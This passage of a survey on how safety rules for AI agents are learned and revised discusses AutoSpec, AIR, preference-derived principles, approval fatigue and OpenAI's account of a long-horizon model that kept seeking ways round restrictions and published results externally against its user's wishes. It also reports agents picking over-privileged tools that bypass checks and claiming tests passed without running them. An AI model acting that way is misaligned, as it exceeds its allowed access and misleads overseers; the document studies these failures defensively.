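In the second iteration, AutoSpec finds one unsafe script that the rule missed. The script steals credentials by starting a separate program to reach the network, so the network-call predicate is never true. The solver finds that this script reads credentials and contacts an external host, which none of the false alarms does. AutoSpec adds a separate rule for that combination and stops with this rule set:

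(network call **and not** package manager) **or** (reads credentials **and** contacts external host)

The rules now catch all 10 unsafe scripts, but they aren't perfect. After the first iteration, they caught nine with a precision of 0.75, so three false alarms remained.

The package-manager exception also creates a gap, since a package manager can install malicious software. If none of the labelled scripts does this, nothing in the labels would lead AutoSpec to narrow the exception.

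Ma and colleagues state that predicates joined by "and" must hold on the same event. In their example, however, the script reads the credentials and contacts the host at different steps, so the new rule would miss it if it tests one event at a time. A predicate that looks back, such as "the agent has read credentials earlier in this run", would solve this. Ma and colleagues allow such predicates, but someone has to write them. The shop's identity rule would need one too.

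### Results in two domains

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 traces in two sets. The coding set has 91 unsafe traces from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky programming tasks, and 100 safe ones that GPT-5.1-Codex generated. The household set has 100 traces of a simulated robot, 52 of them unsafe.

They compared AutoSpec with the unedited expert rules, a language model that classifies traces after seeing five examples of each label, random edits, and a version of AutoSpec that ranks predicates by how many traces they cover instead of using logic programming. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe traces that a method catches, and F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

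| Domain | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Coding | Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
| Coding | Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Coding | AutoSpec without logic programming | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 |
| Coding | AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Household | Expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
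| Household | Language-model classifier | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| Household | Random edits | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Household | AutoSpec without logic programming | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Household | AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The expert rules raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe trace in coding. In the household, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 unsafe traces. AutoSpec reportedly reduced the coding errors to two false alarms and no misses. In the household, it reportedly reduced the misses to three but raised four false alarms.

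Logic programming seems to matter, but the headline claim that it makes F1 up to 4.8 times higher is misleading. That figure compares 0.980 with 0.203 in an experiment that started from a rule that flagged nothing and scored the learned rules on the same traces they were learned from. In the table, the ratio for coding is about two. Making several edits at once also mattered. When AutoSpec could make only one at a time, its F1 in coding fell to 0.72, because an edit that catches a missed violation often causes false alarms that need another edit.

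### Which results come from new traces

The error counts in the table contradict Ma and colleagues' statement that the results come from held-out data. In the household domain, AutoSpec missed three unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.942, which means it caught 49 of 52. The other four rows also imply 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe trace in the dataset. If the test set had contained all of them, there would have been none left to learn from.

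The coding rows don't fit a single test set. The four comparison methods' recall and misses imply 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's zero misses, two false alarms and precision of 0.960 imply 48. AutoSpec's F1 scores also match, to three decimal places, the final scores in the experiment that Ma and colleagues describe as using the same traces for learning and testing. The most likely explanation is that the table shows AutoSpec's performance on traces it had already seen.

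A separate experiment provides better evidence. AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 30%.

| Domain | Precision on new traces | Recall on new traces | F1 on new traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| Household | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.842 |

These scores are still good, and well above the expert rules' scores in the main comparison. But the household score is below the language-model classifier's 0.881, although the two come from different sets of traces. The household test also has only 30 traces. At that size, the reported precision and recall fit either two false alarms and one miss among nine unsafe traces, or four false alarms and two misses among 18.

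The test traces came from a random split of the same dataset, so they resemble the ones AutoSpec learned from. Ma and colleagues call them "incoming" tasks, but the experiment doesn't include any changes to the agent's model, tools or prompt, which AutoSpec is meant to handle.

The coding data may also be too easy. To get safe traces, the researchers prompted one language model for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe ones but did not trigger security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so the researchers had partly arranged for the rules to separate the two groups. The prompting evidently didn't always work, since the expert rules flagged 31 safe traces. The unsafe traces came from a benchmark, so a rule could also succeed by detecting where a trace came from. Coding traces average only 1.4 events, which makes them a poor test of rules about the order of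 events.

### What the predicate library leaves out

People wrote the predicates in advance, between 16 and 24 for each domain. If the shop's library contained no predicates about identity, AutoSpec could not learn the identity rule from any number of labels. But the three bad refunds would still be on its list of missed violations when it stopped, whereas a miner working from unlabelled traces has no such list. Ma and colleagues suggest reading the list to find out which predicates are missing.

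A worse outcome is that an irrelevant predicate happens to fit the labels. Suppose the shop has labelled one bad refund and 12 good ones, and its library has 24 irrelevant predicates, such as "the customer wrote in capitals", each true of 5% of runs independently of the others. The chance that a given predicate is true of the bad refund and none of the good ones is 0.05 × 0.95¹², or 2.7%. The chance that at least one of the 24 fits is about 48%. AutoSpec could then forbid refunds to customers who write in capitals, and its score on the labelled traces would improve.

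When all three bad refunds are labelled, an irrelevant predicate fits only if it is true of all three, and the chance that any of the 24 fits falls to about 0.2%. A few more labelled violations can therefore help far more than many additional safe runs.

People can also reject a silly rule if they understand it. Ten practitioners with experience of machine-learning systems rated AutoSpec's rules and the language-model classifier's explanations from 1 to 5 in four scenarios. They rated AutoSpec's rules as easier to understand (4.97 against 3.45), easier to modify (4.83 against 2.73) and more trustworthy in production (4.80 against 2.77).

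The practitioners saw the correct label for each trace, and nobody asked them to find a faulty rule. When Staats and colleagues gave students such a task, using invariants mined from Java programs, the students kept many incorrect ones. A rule that bans refunds to people who write in capitals is obviously wrong. The mistaken $200 cap is much harder to recognise as wrong, although both rules are easy to understand.

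### Writing a rule after an incident

AutoSpec waits until it has a collection of labelled traces. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, present a system that changes the rules after a single incident. It adapts the procedure that computer security teams follow after an attack:

1. **Detect.** After a tool call, the agent reads the incident rules for that tool. Each rule describes a harmful result in plain language, and the agent's own language model decides whether it has happened.
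2. **Contain.** The agent carries out the rule's instructions for stopping the harm.
3. **Recover.** It restores a safe state if it can, then abandons the task.
4. **Prevent.** It writes a new rule that checks its plans in later tasks and blocks any plan likely to cause the same kind of incident.

In one example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. This matches the incident rule, so the agent deletes the copy and checks for others. It then writes a rule that blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

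Someone has to write AIR's incident rule before the incident happens. Given a rule that exposing sensitive files is harmful, AIR discovers which plans lead to that harm. In the same way, the shop's owner could write "money went to someone who was not the customer" as an incident, and the agent might work out that refunds without an identity check cause it. But AIR checks for incidents immediately after each tool call, and the agent would have to learn that the money had gone to the wrong person, perhaps weeks later when the real customer complained.

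Xiao, Sun and Chen tested AIR with GPT-5 as the agent's model, on coding, household and web-browsing tasks designed to cause harm. People wrote one set of incident rules from the benchmarks' lists of risks, and GPT-5 wrote another from three sample rules and examples of risky tasks. The table gives percentages of all incidents. The published repair and prevention rates for the household and browser rules GPT-5 wrote appear to be percentages of detected incidents only, so they are converted here.

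| Agent | Author of the incident rules | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | People | 567 | 96% | – | 94% |
| Coding | GPT-5 | 557 | 85% | – | 91% |
| Household | People | 143 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Household | GPT-5 | 149 | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Browser | People | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| Browser | GPT-5 | 44 | 89% | 75% | 80% |

The coding rows have no overall repair rate because many of the incidents, such as deleting a file, can't be undone. With GPT-5's rules, the coding agent prevented more incidents than it detected. Since AIR writes a new rule only after detecting an incident, rules written for some tasks presumably covered other tasks too.

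GPT-5's rules did worse in every column. Some were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other dangerous objects, and others were too broad, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard". Some gave impossible instructions, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao, Sun and Chen conclude that people need to check and correct these rules.

The experiment most relevant to discovery tested the plan-checking rules that agents write after incidents. Each agent attempted the same sample of risky tasks three times, keeping and revising its new rules between rounds.

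| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 coding incidents, which is impressive because the agent must have generalised from individual cases. But the agents repeated the tasks they had learned from, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on new ones. All the tasks were also risky, so a rule that blocked every plan would have reduced incidents to zero in the second round and scored better than AIR.

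Xiao, Sun and Chen looked for false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, and found none. With only 50 household tasks, the true rate there could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. The browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons, so it may never have reached the steps where a false alarm was likely. More importantly, the test counted tasks that AIR wrongly flagged as incidents. The paper doesn't report whether the plan-checking rules were active, so we don't know how many legitimate plans those rules would block.

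AIR adds or revises a rule after an incident, but it cannot detect when a rule blocks a good plan, so nothing prompts it to withdraw that rule. A team using AIR would have to review the blocked plans itself. AutoSpec can loosen a rule because it has safe traces to compare with the unsafe ones.

### Principles extracted from preferences

AutoSpec's labels sort traces into safe and unsafe. People often find it easier to compare two answers and choose the better one, and AI companies collect such judgements in large numbers to train their models. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover plain-language principles from them. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method that starts with written principles and uses them to judge a model's answers. The inverse method starts with the judgements and searches for a short list of principles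 that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads a pair of answers, sees which one the person chose, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
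4. The method keeps the principles with the most correct votes after subtracting the incorrect ones.

The researchers test the list by having a language model use it to judge pairs and counting how often the model agrees with the person. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

On 65 new pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements about answers to instructions, GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time when it used the extracted principles and 73% when it chose the better answer without them. The principles added nothing because GPT-4o already shared most of these preferences. So Findeis and colleagues reversed every label, making the worse answer the preferred one. GPT-4o then agreed with only 27% of the labels without principles, but with 66% when it used principles extracted from the reversed labels. The principles therefore carry information from the labels, and the method will extract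 a bad standard as readily as a good one.

It can also extract standards that nobody intended. In two large datasets, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and matched 57–58% of people's choices. Few people would endorse that principle, but those making the choices may have preferred answers with more information, which also tended to be longer.

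### Why several sets of principles fit equally well

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different principles can explain the same judgements, so a good fit doesn't show which ones people used. Suppose the shop's owner compares pairs of refund runs and always prefers the one with an identity check. If the checked run is also one step longer in every pair, "prefer the longer run" matches every choice the owner made. The two principles can be distinguished only if the owner judges a pair in which the shorter run contains the check.

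Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, ran the method with two language models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat's principles favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern or portray a character faithfully. GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invite the user to say more or give practical advice on cash flow. The two lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new judgements, respectively. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it shows that different principles can reproduce judgements about equally well, but not how often this happens.

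A list of principles also does not specify what to do when they conflict. Across three datasets and six models, a language model that read the whole list reproduced 64.5% of new judgements, while a majority vote of the principles reproduced 60.7%. The two procedures gave the same answer on only 73% of pairs, even though they used the same principles. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a list together with the model or procedure that applies it.

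The choice of model matters even for a single principle. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same answer about 72% of the time. One model gave the same answer about 81% of the time when it repeated the task, so roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between models may come from each model's own inconsistency.

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles with a method similar to AutoSpec's. It discards principles that rarely apply or are often wrong, then shows a language model where a mediocre principle succeeds and fails and asks for a better version. Many of the revised principles contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". With these principles, majority voting reproduced 64.6% of judgements, almost as many as the language model's 65.5%. Counterexamples thus made the predictions depend more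 on the written principles and less on the language model, but about a third of the judgements remained unexplained.

Behavioural contracts avoid part of this problem, because a monitor can block an action that violates any clause, without a vote. But preferences don't show which behaviour is unacceptable. Someone who prefers a polite refusal to a curt one may still find both acceptable. To get a clause from such comparisons, the shop would have to ask which runs it would forbid.

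### Hurried approvals

All these methods depend on the people who supply the labels. Ma and colleagues use manually labelled traces but don't report how often different people agreed on the labels. For deployed agents, they propose collecting labels with less effort from users' decisions when an agent asks for permission to act. Approving an action would label it safe, and rejecting it would label it unsafe.

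Users may not be paying attention when they decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

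A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a blog that summarises Anthropic's figures, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent test would be valuable because Anthropic used its safety data to justify relying less on manual approval. However, even a much smaller effect would make the labels unreliable.

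Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous. If users catch dangerous requests at the rate in that test and approve everything else, they reject seven of the 50 and approve the other 43. Judged against these labels, a good rule then ranks below a bad one.

| Rule | F1 by the users' labels | True F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all 50 dangerous requests | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Flags only the seven that users rejected | 1.00 | 0.25 |

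AutoSpec would count the 43 dangerous actions that users approved as false alarms and search for exceptions that allow them. It could discard a perfect rule, and its reported score would rise as a result. Testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the held-out labels would come from the same tired users.

Approvals also leave out many of the cases that matter most, because users label only the actions that the agent asks about. If the shop's agent issues refunds under $50 without asking, a small refund to a fraudster never gets labelled. Permission requests can therefore provide many apparent false alarms but few missed violations, so a system that learned from them would tend to loosen its rules.

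Rejections can be misleading too. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read plans more carefully than individual commands. But a user may reject a plan because it is slow or they have changed their mind. If AutoSpec treated every rejected plan as unsafe, it would forbid harmless actions.

### Getting better labels

A label on a whole trace doesn't identify which step was wrong. This hardly matters for coding traces with one or two events, but in a 15-step household run, any unusual step could look responsible. If the shop's staff marked the refund call itself and chose a reason from a short list, such as "no identity check" or "wrong amount", the algorithm would have far fewer explanations to consider. The chosen reason would also show whether an action was unsafe or the customer merely disliked it.

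Reviewers' answers may depend on how the question is worded. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people might agree to different degrees with "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", and suggests testing pairs of equivalent statements. The shop could ask some reviewers "Was this acceptable?" about a refund, and ask others "Should the system have blocked this?" about the same refund. If the answers often differed, the shop would need to discuss those cases before turning them into labels.

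The shop can also measure its reviewers' attention by mixing simulated refunds that are known to be bad into the runs they review. If they approve half of these, their other approvals are weak evidence that a refund was safe. Having two people label the same sample independently would reveal different problems, such as a rule they interpret differently. It wouldn't reveal a mistake they share, and people's criteria can drift together if they read the same traces.

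Some clauses should not depend on labels. AutoSpec can weaken an expert's rule as well as strengthen it, and a series of careless approvals could lead it to add "unless the refund is under $50" to the identity check. The owner can prevent this by locking the clause, so that the software can still report evidence against it but only the owner can change it.

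## Reports from deployed systems

Companies that run agents every day also change the agents' rules after mistakes, and a few have published accounts of how they do it. These accounts cover larger and messier work than the experiments do. But most come from the teams that made the changes, and they give more detail on what people did than on whether it helped.

### Rules for code that agents write

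*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a software product without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company.

Codex copied patterns that were already in the code, including bad ones, so faults spread. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up by hand, but they couldn't keep up. They wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared code instead of duplicating helper functions, and checking the format of incoming data instead of guessing it. Codex now regularly scans for code that breaks these principles and proposes corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

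The team also uses linters, which are programs that check source code against fixed rules, and structural tests, which check how the parts of the product depend on one another. For instance, each business area has a fixed series of layers, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. The linters' error messages include instructions for Codex on how to fix each violation.

The online note *Spec mining is codification's operational mechanism* presents this work as discovery in three stages: the engineers noticed faults by hand, turned them into tests and lint rules, and then had agents watch for new ones. In Lopopolo's own account, the Friday clean-ups did lead to the golden principles and the scans, but the rule about layers was "an early prerequisite", so the team wrote at least part of its contract in advance. The team also turned review comments and bugs into rules, which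 it usually put in the documentation first and then turned into code if Codex still got things wrong.

Lopopolo's figures measure output. The team merged about 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day, and estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Lopopolo reports no fault rates from before and after the rules, no count of false alarms, and no figure for how long people now spend on clean-up. So we know that the team found the rules useful, but not how many faults the rules prevented.

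The team lets most changes through with few checks because, as Lopopolo puts it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This approach is reasonable for a clumsy helper function, which someone can rewrite the next day, but not for refunds.

Rules also go out of date. The team first put all its guidance in one long instruction file, which soon filled with rules that no longer applied. It replaced this with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and an agent looks for documents that no longer match the code. Lopopolo gives no example of the team withdrawing a bad lint rule, although the team probably added some over five months.

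### A missing rule about sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. During limited internal use, an OpenAI model trained to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one run, the model published results outside the company, although its user wanted them posted only to an internal channel. OpenAI suspended access to the model.

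Many of the existing controls judged one action at a time. In some runs, every step looked acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The refund shop could have the same problem. If its contract requires staff approval for any refund above $42, an agent could settle a $90 claim with three $30 refunds, and each call would pass. The owner may never have thought of this, but after reading the trace would know to cap the total the agent can refund on an order without approval.

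OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run so far and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The evidence that these changes worked is much weaker than the evidence that something was missing. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and that every action they missed was low-severity, but it gives no counts. OpenAI also already knew about these situations, so the replay has the same weakness as AIR's repeated tasks. It says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access, but that is a short time, and it could see only what its monitoring picked up. It made the first version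 of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less, but it doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

### Drafting permissions from logs

Administrators of ordinary computers have drafted rules from recorded behaviour since the 2000s. AppArmor and SELinux are security systems for Linux that limit what each program may do, such as which files it may open. Writing these limits by hand is tedious, because even a simple program may need dozens of files. Both systems therefore offer a way to learn them:

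1. **Log.** The administrator switches on a mode that records every access the current policy doesn't allow, but lets the access go ahead. This is "complain mode" in AppArmor and "permissive mode" in SELinux.
2. **Review.** A tool turns the log entries into proposed rules. AppArmor's tool asks the administrator about the accesses it finds. SELinux's tool, audit2allow, writes rules that permit whatever is in the entries it receives, and the administrator should check them before installing them.
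3. **Enforce.** The administrator switches the system to blocking.
4. **Correct.** If a legitimate task then fails, the administrator looks at the new log entries and widens the policy.

Logging before blocking helps because a program often stops at the first refusal. An administrator who blocked from the start would discover what the program needs one crash at a time.

Cloud companies offer something similar for the accounts that run software on their computers. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer drafts a permission policy from up to 90 days of an account's activity. Google Cloud compares the permissions an account holds with the ones it has used and suggests a smaller set.

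These methods have well-known faults. Like a miner's traces, a log misses rare tasks. A yearly job that is equally likely to run on any day has about a 75% chance of falling outside a 90-day log. Some actions are also never logged. Amazon's drafts leave out the permission to pass a role to another service because the log doesn't record that action.

The draft can also permit too much. As in sandbox mining, it allows whatever happened during logging, including anything an attacker did. SELinux may also refuse access to a file because the file has the wrong label. The fix is to correct the label, but an administrator who runs audit2allow instead gets a rule that removes the error and gives the program more access than it needs. With hundreds of entries to review, people may accept them all, much as coding agents' users do with permission requests.

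AppArmor enforces explicit deny rules even in complain mode, and a team learning an agent's contract could do the same. The shop's owner, for example, could keep enforcing the ban on editing contact details while a checker only logs everything else.

### One list for many tasks

A permission list suits a program that does the same job every day. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse and that the right policy changes with each request. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers manage code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write in the comment box.

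A list drafted from a month of logs would cover the needs of both requests and every other task that month. So the agent could write comments while summarising, which matters if someone has hidden an instruction in the text it is reading. A separate list for each kind of task would help, but somebody would have to define the kinds and a program would have to recognise them reliably.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose letting an agent's permissions expand and shrink. The agent starts with a small permanent set and can borrow more for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. If it keeps borrowing the same permission, the system suggests making it permanent, as in a learning mode, but leaves the decision to the owner.

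Some combinations remain forbidden however often the agent wants them. One rule stops a single session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. The price of borrowing rises as the session gets closer to such a combination. If the session already has a share *φ* of the forbidden properties, the price is multiplied by

1/(1 − *φ*)

The price is 1.5 times the normal one with one of the three properties, and three times with two. The system does not allow all three at any price. A log could help set the permanent permissions, but people have to write the forbidden combinations in advance. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

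### Permissions that agents use but don't need

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one company's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Drafting permissions from logs would remove most of the unused ones, since it keeps only those an account has used, but it can't remove a permission that an agent uses unnecessarily.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that agents often do this. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three gave the agent more power than it needed. For instance, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the standard personnel form or write directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks. The agent had five turns, and the ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

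The study counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models made such choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Failures made these choices more likely. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool straight away in five scenarios, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the same scenarios on eight models. They also counted every use of a powerful tool, including uses after the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Even those uses were unnecessary, because each ordinary tool in their version worked on the second call.

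| Model | Used a powerful tool too early, original study | Used a powerful tool too early, new study | Used a powerful tool at any point, new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

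The last column matters most for permissions drafted from logs, because a log contains every use, early or late. Nobody has yet tested such drafting on these runs. A simple tool grants a permission if the agent has used it even once. If an agent writes directly to the database in only 5% of its runs, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 runs includes a direct write (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the drafted policy would then probably allow direct writes permanently.

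The problem arises less often in practice than in these scenarios, where every ordinary tool failed on its first call. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 70.4% of scenarios when tools failed, but in only 8.1% when nothing failed. An outage is therefore a bad time to record an agent's normal behaviour. A reviewer could remove the unnecessary permissions, but would need to know that a narrower tool could have done the job, which the log of a successful database write doesn't show.

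### Sorting failures into types

A team with many failed runs can sort them before writing any rules. The best-known scheme for multi-agent systems is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed it from 150 traces, and people applying it agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). It has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the full collection. The traces come from set tasks, not from customers' work.

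Such a scheme can help a team decide where to look for clauses. One of the 14 types is "Fails to ask for clarification", and a team that sees it often could require its agent to ask before acting on an ambiguous request, though the team would still have to define "ambiguous".

A small sample of runs reveals the common types of failure but can miss rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but on average only 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 contained 95%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. The rarest labels included misreading a tool's output, which could easily lead to a wrong refund. These percentages are upper limits, because they count only the types found in the 3,211 runs.

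A scheme also reflects the systems it came from. MAST came from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that each keep their own private information. Several of MAST's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, did not occur there. The agents also failed in ways that MAST has no type for, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

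The bigger problem with collecting only failures is that successful runs may contain the same behaviour. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, at least 59% of runs in each group repeated a step, so a clause against repetition would flag most of the successful runs too. Incorrect checking separated the groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. However, this label partly depends on the outcome, because a reviewer who knows that an agent accepted a wrong answer will probably say the agent checked it badly.

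### Turning bad decisions into tests

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, use failures to test other models. They collected 252,557 sessions over six weeks from two deployed systems, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general tasks. Their software builds a test in five steps:

1. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without running them.
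2. A program scans the sessions for signs of it, such as a claim about tests with no test command before it.
3. A small language model reads the candidates and confirms which ones show the behaviour.
4. The software cuts each confirmed trace just before the agent's bad decision.
5. Another model writes the next turn from that point, and three language models grade it from 0 to 5. An average of 4 or more is a pass.

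The shop could do this with runs 18 to 20, in which the agent skipped the identity check. It would cut each trace after the order lookup and see what a new model does next, without moving any money.

Min and colleagues produced 107 sets of tests with 4,125 cases. Two people independently checked a sample of 100 cases and agreed in 84 of them that the original agent had shown the unwanted behaviour. Nine leading models passed 26.7% of the cases on average. They did best at producing well-formed tool calls (67.9%) and worst at making a required check before continuing (8.1%).

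A response could count towards the 73% failure rate without showing the unwanted behaviour, if it was poor in some other way. Only 38% of the failed responses clearly showed the behaviour, which is about 28% of all responses. Each case comes from a moment when a deployed agent went wrong, so the cases are unusually hard and don't measure how often models skip checks in everyday work.

The developer has to name the behaviour before TraceDance starts, so most of the discovery happens beforehand. Min and colleagues did search for new behaviours once, to build a catalogue. A language model read 20,000 sessions and listed possible problems, another grouped them, and people chose the recurring ones that a program could locate. The catalogue therefore omits faults that leave no visible sign in the trace, such as a promise the shop never authorised. The cases also include no moments when the agent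 should have gone ahead without checking, so an agent that checked everything might score well. Min and colleagues have not yet studied whether developers who use these tests end up with better agents.

### What a comparison group adds

Teams tend to add clauses after a bad spell, which makes the clauses look more effective than they are. Suppose bad refunds at the shop occur at random, averaging two a month. One month there are five, so the owner adds a clause. Even if the clause does nothing, the next month has about a 95% chance of having fewer than five, and the owner might credit the clause for the improvement. The same thing can happen to any team that reports fewer faults after an incident. Codex's engineers and OpenAI's safety staff had no comparison group to rule it out.

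Another study's earlier results are not a safe substitute for a team's own baseline. Llama 3.1 8B chose powerful tools too early in 55.9% of scenarios in one study and 12.9% in another, although the scenarios were the same. A team that had introduced a new rule between the two studies could have wrongly credited the rule with the large drop.

The experiment by Parkinson and colleagues shows how much a proper comparison can reveal. They tested whether agents choose better when each tool's description states how powerful it is. One group of runs had that information, another had an instruction to use as little power as possible, and a third had both. A further group had an irrelevant note in the same format, giving the tool's response time. The results for DeepSeek-v3.2 were:

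| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished the task without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 18.6% | 3.9% |
| An irrelevant note | 30.7% | 3.1% |
| Each tool's power | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| An instruction to use little power | 5.0% | 18.8% |
| Both the power and the instruction | 0.9% | 30.7% |

The irrelevant note made the model behave worse, so simply adding text to a tool's description can change an agent's choices. The information about power cut early use of powerful tools by 13 percentage points, but the last column shows that the model mostly tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding the instruction had a much larger effect on how often the model finished the job safely.

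The shop could run a similar test on a clause such as "Hand refunds over $200 to staff". A program would assign each conversation at random either to a checker that enforces the clause or to one that only logs what it would have blocked. Staff who don't know which group a refund came from would then judge whether it was right. The owner shouldn't test the identity check this way, because half the fraudsters would get through. Instead, the owner could compare two ways of enforcing it, such as sending a code by phone or by email, so that every customer is still checked.
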